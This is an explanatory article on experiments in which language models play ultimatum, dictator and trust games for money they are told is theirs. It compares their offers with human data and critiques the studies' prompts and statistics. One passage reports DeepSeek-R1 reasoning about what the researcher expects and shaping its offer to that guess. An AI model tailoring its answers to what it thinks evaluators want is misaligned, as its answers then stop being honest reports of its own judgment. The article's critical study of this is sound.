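# Language models as players with their own payoff in ultimatum, dictator and trust games

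## What are these games, and what does it mean to give a language model a payoff?

The ultimatum game, the dictator game and the trust game are short experiments in which two people divide money under fixed rules. Economists have run the ultimatum game since 1982, and the other two became standard in the 1990s. The games are interesting largely because people do not play them as a purely selfish player would. Since about 2022, researchers have run the same games with large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT. In many of these experiments, researchers use the prompt, the text the model receives, to tell the model that it is one of the players and that part of the money belongs to it.

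A player's payoff is whatever that player holds when the game ends. Human subjects in a laboratory are paid in cash, but a language model's payoff is usually just a sentence stating what it receives. This makes the model's results harder to interpret than the human results they resemble.

### The rules, and how a selfish player would play

In the ultimatum game, a proposer has $10 and suggests a division, say $6 for herself and $4 for the responder. If the responder accepts the offer, each gets the suggested amount. If he rejects it, both get nothing. The game ends after his decision either way.

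Game theorists work out what selfish players would do by starting from the last decision and working back, a method called backward induction. The responder moves last. If he is offered $4, he chooses between $4 and nothing, so he accepts. For the same reason he accepts $1, or even one cent. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount she can, one cent, and keeps $9.99. (At an offer of zero the responder gains nothing by either answer, so there is a second solution in which she offers zero and he accepts.) This kind of solution is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan remains the best one from every point in the game onward. That condition rules out empty threats. The responder may swear beforehand to refuse anything under $5, but once he is offered $1, keeping his word costs him a dollar. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig,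 2026), an ultimatum experiment with six language models, uses this equilibrium as its benchmark for rational play.

The dictator game removes the responder's veto. A dictator with $10 gives the recipient any amount from nothing to the full $10. This is the only decision in the game, so a selfish dictator gives zero and keeps the full $10. The game is a cleaner test of generosity than the ultimatum game, where a proposer may make a generous offer only out of fear that the responder will refuse a lower one.

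In the trust game two players, the trustor and the trustee, each start with $10. The trustor may send any part of her money to the trustee, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then decides how much to send back. Suppose the trustor sends $5. The trustee receives $15 on top of his own $10, and if he returns half of the $15, the trustor ends with $12.50 and he ends with $17.50, so both gain. But a selfish trustee returns nothing, since the trustor has no further move. A selfish trustor foresees this and sends nothing. Both end with $10, although they would have had $40 between them if she had sent everything. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* points out that only the prospect of meeting again would give a selfish trustor a reason to send money.

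### What people do

Human proposers offer far more than one cent. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The median sum to be divided was $10, close to the amount in the toy example. Group averages ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan, though groups that small are weak evidence about a country. The most common offer is an even split, according to the meta-analyses that Araujo and Uhlig summarise, and the average is a little above 40% because most of the other proposers offer less than half.

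Responders mainly reject low offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of the ultimatum and dictator games, reports from earlier reviews that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less of the total. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to leave the proposer with nothing.

How the experimenter puts the question to the responder also matters. In most studies, the responder accepts or rejects an actual offer. In others, he states in advance his minimum acceptable share, the smallest he would take. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher in studies where responders stated a minimum. Araujo and Uhlig ask their models for a minimum acceptable share, so the overall human rejection rate of 16%, which comes mostly from people answering actual offers, is a poor comparison for their responder results.

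Dictators give less than proposers offer. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28.3% of the money. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, records that two later researchers found Engel's analysis robust with one important exception, his coding of games in which the dictator may also take money from the recipient. The gap between 28% and the average ultimatum offer of 40% is a rough measure of how much of an ultimatum offer is caution and how much is something else. It is rough because the two averages come from different samples and because the gap is not universal. *Social preferences across different populations* reports weaker evidence in poorer countries that ultimatum and dictator offers differ at all. Gifts fell by about half when Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran dictator games in the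 1990s in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what.

The usual reference point for trust is a small 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) reports that 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, and that the average was $5.16 out of $10. In *Trust games* (2011), Johnson and Mislin collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends on whether payment is random and whether the other player is simulated. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version with 84 games, they traced about 40% of the variance in trust to changes in the experimental protocol. So "about half" is a fair first guess for the share human trustors send, but the share varies with the experiment's design.

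### A formula for disliking inequality

Economists have several explanations for these departures from selfish play. The one with the simplest mathematics is inequality aversion, a willingness to give up payoff in order to reduce the gap between oneself and the other player. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put it into a formula in 1999. For two players i and j, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ(x) = xᵢ − αᵢ max{xⱼ − xᵢ, 0} − βᵢ max{xᵢ − xⱼ, 0}

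Here xᵢ is player i's own money and xⱼ is the other player's. The weight αᵢ measures how much player i minds being behind, and βᵢ measures how much player i minds being ahead. At most one penalty applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that βᵢ ≤ αᵢ, so being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead, and that 0 ≤ βᵢ < 1, so nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. A selfish player has both weights at zero.

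Now let a dictator with $10 give away s dollars. She keeps 10 − s. As long as s is no more than 5 she is ahead by 10 − 2s, and her utility is

U = (10 − s) − β(10 − 2s) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each dollar she gives, up to $5, costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so it changes her utility by 2β − 1. She therefore gives until the split is even if β is above 1/2, and gives nothing if it is below. Beyond $5 she would fall behind, and each further dollar would lower her utility by 1 + 2α, so she never gives more than half. An even split is worth 5 to her whatever β is, while keeping everything is worth 4 if β = 0.6 and 6 if β = 0.4.

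The formula therefore predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or half, unless β is exactly 1/2, in which case every gift up to half is equally good. In early experiments, however, about a third of dictators gave nothing, about a fifth split evenly, and nearly half did something else. To predict a gift of $3, the formula would have to be nonlinear. The threshold is still useful for interpreting experiments because it shows how little an even split reveals about β. For example, dictators with β = 0.51 and β = 0.99 would both give $5.

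The other weight, α, determines the smallest offer a responder will accept in the ultimatum game. Rejection leaves both players with nothing, so its utility is zero. Accepting s dollars, with s at most 5, has utility s − α(10 − 2s), which is zero or more only if s ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α). The minimum is $2 when α = 1/3 and about $3.33 when α = 1, and it stays below $5 for any α. Even a completely selfish proposer who knows the responder's α has to offer at least this minimum to avoid rejection, so a fair-looking ultimatum offer is weak evidence that the proposer is fair-minded.

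Small rule changes can alter why a player would refuse an offer. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tested language models on written scenarios, some of which they call ultimatum games. In these games the proposer keeps her share even if the responder refuses, because the researchers found it too hard to generate convincing stories in which she would lose it too. By refusing, the responder loses his own share and widens the gap between them. A player with the Fehr–Schmidt utility would therefore accept any positive offer up to half, however strongly he disliked having less than the proposer. Chan and colleagues instead interpret a refusal as a response to injured reputation, so their results are not comparable with those from the standard game.

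### Three ways to seat a model at the table

A language model can enter these games in three different positions, and the same answer means something different in each.

A language model can predict what a person would do. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023, first circulated in 2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai gave models a scene in which Mr. Wagner has $10, takes $6 for himself and offers Ms. Huang $4. The text stopped mid-sentence, just before Ms. Huang's decision. They then compared the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" as the next word, for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names. With the largest model they tried in this game, acceptance followed the human pattern closely, as simulated responders nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted 10% or less. With the smaller models, the size of the offer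 made no difference. Acceptance also varied with the players' genders. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man only 20% of the time.

The match with human data is less impressive because, as Aher and colleagues concede, the training data almost certainly contained descriptions of the experiments they were replicating. They wrote new material for their other three experiments but kept the ultimatum game in its textbook form. The models are also long obsolete. In this design, the money belongs to Ms. Huang, a fictional character, and nobody claims that it is the model's.

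The model can also play as itself, with an own-payoff prompt that addresses it directly instead of giving it a character. The model is then the beneficiary, meaning whoever is said to receive the payoff. Araujo and Uhlig tell the model, "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person", then give the rule about acceptance and ask how much it proposes and why. In another version, the other player is also an AI model.

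The model can also decide for a human, or advise one, so that the human receives the payoff. In Araujo and Uhlig's human-payoff prompt, a user writes "I have $10 to distribute between myself and someone else" and asks how much to propose. Comparing this prompt with the own-payoff prompt could show whether ownership affects the model's choice, but the wording differs in other ways too. The user's message opens with a request for help with an economic problem. On the responder side, the model has to name the lowest share it *would* accept when playing for itself, but the lowest share the human *should* accept when advising. If the answers differ, the cause could be the change in who owns the money or the move from acting to giving advice.

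### What the model's payoff consists of

In one run of Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, a program sends the model the own-payoff prompt about $10 and tells it to reply in a fixed format with a rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to distribute. Suppose the model answers "keep 5, distribute 5". The researchers keep the answer if it is complete and the two amounts add up to ten, and otherwise discard it. For the next of the 50 repetitions, they clear the model's context, the text it has in view, and start a new instance. Nobody transfers the $5. Araujo and Uhlig describe no payment to any model, the model has no account to receive one, and the instance that "earned" the money is gone by the next repetition. The other player gets nothing either, and does not have to be present, because the researchers question proposers and responders in separate runs.

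The model's payoff is a sentence in the prompt and a number in the reply, and nothing is paid out. This is usually called a hypothetical payoff. Experimental economists distrust such payoffs even with human subjects. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out studies without real money, and *Social preferences across different populations* applies the same rule, on the grounds that there is no reason to expect a dictator to choose the same way when the earnings are imaginary. An own-payoff experiment with hypothetical payoffs would therefore not have qualified for the meta-analyses that supply its human benchmark. It is also unclear whether a choice over money that never arrives can show self-interest at all. A few experimenters have tried to get around this with a machine incentive, which is something actually bought or allocated because of the model's choice, such as paid usage of that model. The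 prompt is still the model's only source of information about the payment.

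## How do models divide money that they are told is theirs?

In the ultimatum game, many language models offer the other player between a third and a half of the money when the prompt tells them that they keep the rest. People make similar offers. But even a selfish proposer could offer this much to avoid a refusal.

### Why a selfish proposer may offer 40%

Suppose a proposer believes that the responder is more likely to accept higher offers, with the probabilities below. Her expected share is the share she would keep multiplied by the probability that he accepts.

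| Offer | Chance that the responder accepts | Share she keeps if he accepts | Her expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 90% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 70% | 56% |
| 40% | 0.95 | 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A selfish proposer with these beliefs offers 40%, but a small change in her beliefs would change the offer. If she thought a 30% offer had a 0.85 chance of being accepted instead of 0.8, her expected share from it would be 59.5% and she would offer 30%. Someone who sees only the 40% offer cannot tell whether she is selfish or likes fair outcomes.

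We can use the dictator game to distinguish selfish players from fair ones. A selfish player who offers 40% in the ultimatum game gives nothing in the dictator game, a gap of 40 percentage points. A player who splits evenly out of fairness gives 50% in both games, so her gap is zero. The dictator gift therefore measures generosity, and the gap between the two amounts measures how much the player adds to avoid a refusal.

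The gap between a player's ultimatum offer and her dictator gift should never be negative. Her dictator gift produces the division she likes best, so a lower ultimatum offer would propose a division she likes no better, and the responder would be no more likely to accept it. This holds for any player who cares only about the final amounts, including a selfish player and one with the Fehr–Schmidt utility, provided that responders accept higher offers at least as often as lower ones. If a player does offer less in the ultimatum game, either the player has misunderstood the game or something other than the payoffs is affecting the choice.

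### Ten models in a high-stakes experiment from India

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) measured this gap in ten models. Its design comes from an experiment published in 2011 by Andersen and colleagues, who ran the ultimatum game with 916 people in villages in northeast India, where wages were low enough for the researchers to offer very large sums. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages.

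Polachek and colleagues kept these four stakes and added a fifth of 200,000 rupees. They also wrote a dictator game version of the instructions, changing as little as possible. Some of the villagers had earned an average of 493 rupees in an earlier task, so the researchers told the model in half of the runs that it already had 493 rupees and in the other half that it had none. They requested 150 answers for each combination of the two games, two levels of wealth and five stakes, which made 3,000 answers from each model.

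Two features of the prompt affect how to interpret the answers. First, it says that the money is "yours to keep" and that the player will receive it in cash, but it begins by telling the model to respond "as if you are human". The model is therefore partly playing for itself and partly imitating a person. Second, the prompt includes an argument from the original instructions that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the lowest offer leaves the proposer with the most. Andersen's team included this argument to draw out low offers, and it seems to have worked. Their human proposers offered 19% on average, less than half the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found across many studies.

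The figures below are simple averages over the five stakes. The identifiers in the paper's appendix show that the model labeled GPT-5.1 was actually GPT-5 and the one labeled Opus 4.1 was actually Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.8% | 3.3% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.4% | 22.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 34.1% | +11.2 |
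| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.9% | 15.1% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.7% | 41.0% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.5% | 6.8% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 46.2% | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 22.5% | 48.8% | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.1% | 34.6% | −29.5 |

Five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the textbook selfish player. It gave nothing in almost every dictator run, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved more like the proposer in the worked example, giving 3% of the money as dictator and offering 19% when the responder could refuse. GPT-5 gave a third of the money even as dictator and offered only 11 percentage points more in the ultimatum game.

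The other five models have negative gaps, which a fixed preference for money or fairness cannot explain. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish a game with a veto from a game without one. That may be right, but the ultimatum prompt also contains a stronger argument for a low offer. The dictator prompt says only that the smallest gift leaves the proposer with the most money, while the ultimatum prompt adds reasons why the responder will accept it. Kimi K1.5 offered exactly one rupee in every ultimatum run at the two smallest stakes, as that prompt recommends. If the model had based its offers on the assumption that the responder would accept, it would have treated the two games alike and its gap would have been close to zero. Its gap of −30 points looks more like the result of following a suggestion than of calculating the best offer.

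DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the two published examples, where the stake was 20 rupees, the reasoning includes the name of the ultimatum game, the claim that people often refuse offers below 20%, and the remark that "the experiment is nudging me towards offering 1". In one example the model then goes back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees, and much of its argument is about what the user wants and what a human participant would do. Both examples lean towards 5 rupees, but an answer reached this way is at least partly a guess about what the researcher expects.

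### Stakes, wealth and one repeated sentence

Human proposers in the Indian experiment offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Only 24 people made an offer at the highest stake, so the 12% figure is imprecise. At all four stakes, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered more than the villagers did on average, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less. The other four models offered more than the villagers at some stakes and less at others. The villagers had read a passage arguing for low offers, so the models are being compared with people under the same pressure to offer little.

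Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily as a percentage of the stakes as the stakes rose. Polachek and colleagues suggest that it may be able to take the value of the stakes into account. A simpler reading is that it offers a few rupees whatever the stakes, which is a smaller percentage of a larger sum. Its average offers come to roughly 1, 3, 6 and 20 rupees at the four original stakes.

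The shares the other models gave changed with the stakes in ways that are hard to connect with the payoffs. As a dictator, GPT-5 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in every run at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly 20% in every run at 2,000. There is no obvious reason to be less generous at 2,000 rupees. Running one prompt 150 times shows precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but it is not like asking 150 people, and it does not show how the model would respond to a different prompt.

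Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered its ultimatum offer in nine of the ten cases. The reduction was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and between 1 and 4 for the others. Wealth had no significant effect on the villagers' offers. A richer proposer can reasonably offer less, because someone with savings can better afford to risk a refusal. But that explanation works best when the savings are large relative to the stake, and 493 rupees is tiny compared with a stake of 200,000.

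The researchers then ran a second version of the ultimatum prompt that repeated the instruction to respond as if human just before the model answered. This added no new information, because the original prompt already began with that instruction, but offers rose by 30 points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for GPT-4. They hardly changed for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 runs. Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers had been lower than its dictator gifts by about the same amount as its increase, so repeating one sentence would roughly close that gap. Polachek and colleagues interpret these shifts as sensitivity to wording, not knowledge of how people behave. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, found more generally that a pattern fitted to a model's choices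 under some wordings often predicts its choices worse under another wording with the same payoffs.

### Offers without the advice, and models from 2026

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games with instructions that do not recommend a low offer. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as some released in 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's Claude models offered between 40% and 50% of 100 tokens, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Claude Opus 4.5 had offered 19% in the Indian design, and about 40% once its researchers repeated the sentence about responding as a human. The passage recommending a low offer in that design's prompt therefore probably explains much of the 19% result.

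Affonso's figures are harder to interpret as generosity, because most of the games ran for ten rounds with the same opponent. In a repeated game, even a selfish proposer has to consider how the responder will react in later rounds as well as the current one. The most advanced models also had only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, and the opponents were simple programs following fixed rules. The battery included a dictator game, but Affonso does not break down the gifts by model, so the gap cannot be calculated.

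The differences were wider in the trust games, where the models ranged from 0.03 (GPT-5 Nano) to 0.66 (Claude Opus 4.5) on an index from 0 to 1. Affonso compares this with human trustors, who send about half of their money. A trustor who cares only about her own payoff may still send money if she expects to get more back. Affonso puts the human rate of return at about 37% of the tripled amount, or roughly $1.11 for each dollar sent.

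In Affonso's other games, the last round offers another way to separate strategy from generosity. Many of these games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating can earn a player more while rounds remain, because the other player can retaliate against defection. That reason disappears in the last round, as the fear of refusal does in the dictator game. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 30% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in the ninth and 57% in the tenth. Affonso interprets the Claude pattern as cooperation valued for its own sake, but concedes that these models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

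Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated and extended Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment with five consumer chatbots and reports average offers between 30% and 47%. These results fit with Affonso's, but they deserve little weight because the reported number of decisions doesn't match the design. Five chatbots, four scenarios, four stakes and ten repetitions make 800 proposer decisions, but Gu counts 6,832. The experiment also compares different products, not successive versions of the same one, so it cannot show that models are becoming more human.

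Gu also reports that the chatbots gave up between 25% and 63% of the payoff they could have had. These percentages depend heavily on which offers responders would accept. With the acceptance probabilities in the worked example, a proposer who offers 40% gives up nothing, because no other offer would earn more on average. If responders accepted one cent, a proposer making the same offer would give up about 40% of the money.

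### Half or nothing

In the dictator game, several models settle on a few round numbers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the player could give any part of 30 cents to a recipient called Person X. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave exactly 15 cents in every trial under one description of Person X and nothing in every trial under another. GPT-4o gave close to 15 cents under both. No model gave more than half, while eight human participants gave all 30 cents.

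The Fehr–Schmidt formula also predicts that a dictator will give half or nothing, depending on whether β, the dislike of being ahead, is above or below 1/2. But β would have to cross that threshold when the description of the recipient changes, so it cannot be a fixed property of the model. People respond to the recipient as well. In a 2019 version of the experiment with human players, the median gifts were also 15 cents and nothing.

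An even split has several possible explanations, and changing how much the recipient gets for each dollar given can separate them. One of the prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model $100 and multiplies whatever it gives by four, so a gift of $20 leaves both players with $80. The prompt describes the model only as "a decision maker" and doesn't tell it to act human. A player with the Fehr–Schmidt utility and a β above 0.2 would stop at $20, since giving more would put her behind. An altruist who values the other player's dollar at more than a quarter of her own would give the full $100. A model that has only learned to answer "half" would give $50, leaving itself with $50 and the recipient with $200.

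Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, tried to determine why two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, gave money away. They concluded that GPT-3.5's gifts reflected a focal point, a number that stands out as the obvious answer, rather than a concern for fairness. For GPT-4o, they found that altruism explained the gifts better than inequality aversion did.

### When there is no half to give

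An even split is easy to find when players divide money, but much less obvious when they divide objects. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used objects, and gave seven models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Terra, the same problems that 150 people had answered. In a typical problem, the player is one of four pirates who have divided ten items of treasure. The player values all ten items at $236 and has received a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to the player. That is more than a proportional share, which would be $59, but another pirate may hold a bundle that the player values more.

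When the researchers asked whether the share was acceptable, most models accepted it less often than people did. When every pirate's bundle was visible, people accepted their share 73% of the time, GPT-5.6-Terra 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28%. The models accepted envy-free divisions, in which nobody prefers another player's bundle, more often than people did, but they accepted other divisions much less often.

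In another version, the player could swap bundles with one of the other pirates and knew how each of them valued the two bundles. When a swap would benefit both, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. Some people made swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, the nearest equivalent to a dictator's gift. Most of the models never did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave away 22% of the money as a dictator in the Indian design, was more likely than people to make swaps that helped only itself.

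Han and colleagues attribute the swaps that left people worse off to concern for others, but some may have been mistakes. People also missed more than half of the swaps that would have made both sides better off, which suggests that many were not comparing the values carefully. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the models' refusal to make swaps that left them worse off, since they seldom missed one that helped both sides.

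The form of the question also affected how the models reasoned. Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and a smaller DeepSeek model. When the models were asked whether to swap, between 65% and 97% of their reasoning concerned the player's own payoff, except in divisions that were already envy-free. When they were asked whether the share was acceptable, with the same information about everyone's values, between 56% and 95% of their reasoning appealed to envy-freeness. Replacing the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees made much less difference.

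## Do models offer a different share when the money belongs to a human?

Some models do, but rarely in the direction that self-interest would suggest. In the ultimatum experiment by Araujo and Uhlig, four of the six models offered a smaller share on average when the money belonged to a human user than when it was their own, although a selfish player has no reason to be more careful with someone else's money. But the prompts also differed in ways other than who owned the money, and the size and direction of the difference depend on who the responder is and how much money is at stake.

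### Sixteen situations, six models

Araujo and Uhlig varied three features of the game: whether the money belonged to the model or to a human it advised, whether the responder was a person or another AI model, and whether the stake was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. They covered the 16 resulting situations with four prompts, one for each pairing of owner and responder.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. The "B" in a name stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of size. Araujo and Uhlig ran every model except GPT-5 mini on a laptop, so the results mostly concern small models.

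They began with 100 repetitions per situation and later settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. The published totals suggest that they used 50 only for GPT-5 mini. That would give 800 answers, and GPT-5 mini has 779, while Gemma has 1,600.

The table shows each model's average offer and how many percentage points each feature added or removed.

| Model | Average offer | Advising a human | Human responder | Stake ten times larger |
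|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10.2 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −1.1 | −23.6 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 33.1% | −12.8 | +27.2 | −4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −71.6 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +0.9 | +6.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5.3 | +12.9 | −15.6 |

Llama 3.3 70B's offers change by far the most when the money belongs to a human. The average changes for Gemma and Mistral are too small to distinguish from zero, but Gemma's average is small because two large effects cancel out. When advising a human, Gemma offered 15 points more to another AI and 17 points less to a person.

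For four of the models, offers depended more on who the responder was than on who owned the money. Gu also found that all five consumer chatbots offered more to human responders, by 4 to 25 points, and reports that this held even when the chatbot was not acting for a human.

### Offers to a person

The situations with a human responder are closest to the human experiments. Araujo and Uhlig do not report the average offer in each of their 16 situations, but the offers can be estimated from an equation they fitted to all of them. For GPT-5 mini at $10, the equation gives an estimated offer of 8.8% when the model plays for itself against another AI. A human responder adds 7.9 points, bringing the offer to about 17%. If the model is instead advising a human, and the responder is still human, the offer falls by 7.0 points because the owner is human and by another 8.1 for the combination of human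 owner and human responder, to about 2%.

| Model | Own $10 | Human's $10 | Own $10,000 | Human's $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 2% | 19% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | −2% | 29% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 50% | 49% | 50% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 113% | 1% | 32% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 70% | 57% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 85% | 84% | 40% |

Two of these numbers are impossible, because nobody can offer 113% or −2% of the money. The equation assumes that the offer changes by the same number of percentage points each time the stake grows tenfold. If the actual offers change irregularly, the equation's estimates can be far off.

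We can infer Llama 3.3 70B's actual offers by combining the line with Araujo and Uhlig's separate figure for the payoff the model gave up. If the model gave the same number of answers at each stake and those answers varied little, the only offers that fit both are 90% of $10, all of $100, all of $1,000 and none of $10,000. By the same method, it advised a human with $10,000 to offer at least 20%, so the largest ownership effect in the experiment reverses at the highest stake.

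DeepSeek offers an average of 12.8 percentage points less of a human's money than of its own, mostly because of games against another AI. With $10 at stake, it offers another AI 54% of its own money but only 10% of the human's. When the responder is a person, it offers 50% of its own money and 49% of the human's. Llama 3.2 3B gives away a slightly larger share of the human's money than of its own at $10, but less than half as large a share at $10,000.

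GPT-5 mini has the most consistent gap, since it offers a person less of the human's money than of its own at both ends of the range. People often refuse offers as low as 20%, so a user who followed its advice and offered a real person 2% would probably end up with nothing. The offer GPT-5 mini makes with its own money would have some chance of being accepted.

### Larger stakes

Offers fell as the stakes rose in four of the six models, which Araujo and Uhlig describe as a move towards the rational benchmark. Llama 3.2 3B's offer, averaged over all owners and responders, fell from about 83% of $10 to 44% of $10,000. An offer of 44% is typical of people and far above the one cent a textbook proposer would offer.

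The stake effect also depends on who owns the money. In games against another AI, Gemma's fitted offer falls from 50% of $10 to 5% of $10,000 when the money is its own, but rises from about zero to 86% when the money is a human's. No obvious attitude to ownership would produce both patterns. Polachek and colleagues tested larger models and found only one in ten whose ultimatum offers fell steadily as the stakes rose, so even the tendency to offer less at high stakes may be particular to these six models.

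Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models differ from one another but are predictable, because the full equation accounts for 84% to 94% of the variation in offers for four of them. It accounts for 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral. High figures are easier to reach here than in an experiment with people, because the equation uses eight numbers to describe 16 situations. In most situations a model also gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, and its offers are predictable in that sense.

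### What the models wrote about their offers

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' written rationales into three groups. In "Spock mode", the model reasons backwards from the responder's decision and offers as little as possible. In "human mode", it appeals to fairness. In "altruistic mode", it offers well over half.

Fear of refusal is the main theme of the rationales for the altruistic offers. In the first version of the paper, published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, Araujo and Uhlig suggested that training on human ratings had made the models too polite. In the abstract of a revised version, they instead attribute these offers to the risk of refusal.

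A selfish proposer would offer 81% out of caution, as Llama 3.2 3B does with its own $10, only if she thought the responder would probably refuse an even split. Even if the responder is certain to accept 81%, she keeps only 19%. An even split leaves her with 50% if accepted, so it earns her more on average when the chance of acceptance is above 38% (0.19 divided by 0.50). People almost always accept an even split, so a model that offers 81% to avoid refusal has either misjudged the responder or isn't weighing its own share against the risk.

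Some of the game theory in the rationales is wrong. A few models call the ultimatum game zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both players with nothing, or recommend tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game with one round. Araujo and Uhlig also count as a mistake the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player can gain by changing only their own, but that claim can be defended. If the responder plans to refuse anything below 90%, the proposer's best reply is to offer 90%. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, though not a subgame-perfect one, because the responder's threat to refuse less isn't credible.

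One published rationale casts doubt on whether the models track whose money it is. Mistral, advising a human who was playing against an AI responder, recommended offering $9 of the $10 while "not leaving myself completely destitute". The $10 belonged to the user, but the rationale describes it as the writer's own. Mistral may have been drafting the user's reasoning in the first person, or it may have taken the role of the player. Either way, its answer is poor evidence of how it treats someone else's money.

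The answer format may have added to the confusion. In the prompt, the amount "to distribute" between the two players is the whole $10, but in the required answer, "distribute" means only the other player's part. A model that kept the prompt's meaning would enter 0 to keep and 10 to distribute, and would look perfectly altruistic. Both owners' prompts have this ambiguity, so it can't by itself explain a gap between them, but it is a reason to be cautious about offers close to 100%.

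### How much money did they leave on the table?

Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much of the proposer's possible payoff each offer gives up. They assume that the responder accepts any offer at or above some threshold and refuses anything lower. The most the proposer can earn is then the stake minus the threshold, and the forgone share is

(maximum payoff − actual payoff) / maximum payoff

The threshold for human responders is set at 25%, so a proposer dividing $10 can keep at most $7.50. A proposer who offers $5 keeps $5, a third less than the maximum, and one who offers $2 is refused and earns nothing.

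Against human responders, GPT-5 mini gave up about 60% of the maximum when playing with its own money and 92% when playing with the human's. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 97% with its own money and 83% with the human's. GPT-5 mini mostly lost money by offering too little, whereas Llama, at most stakes, lost its own money by offering too much.

The sharp 25% threshold exaggerates some of the losses, because real responders differ in which offers they accept. In the previous section's worked example, a 20% offer succeeds half the time, and a proposer who makes it gives up about 30% of the best expected payoff. Under the 25% rule, she gives up all of it. An even split costs her about 12% with the example's acceptance probabilities and 33% under the rule.

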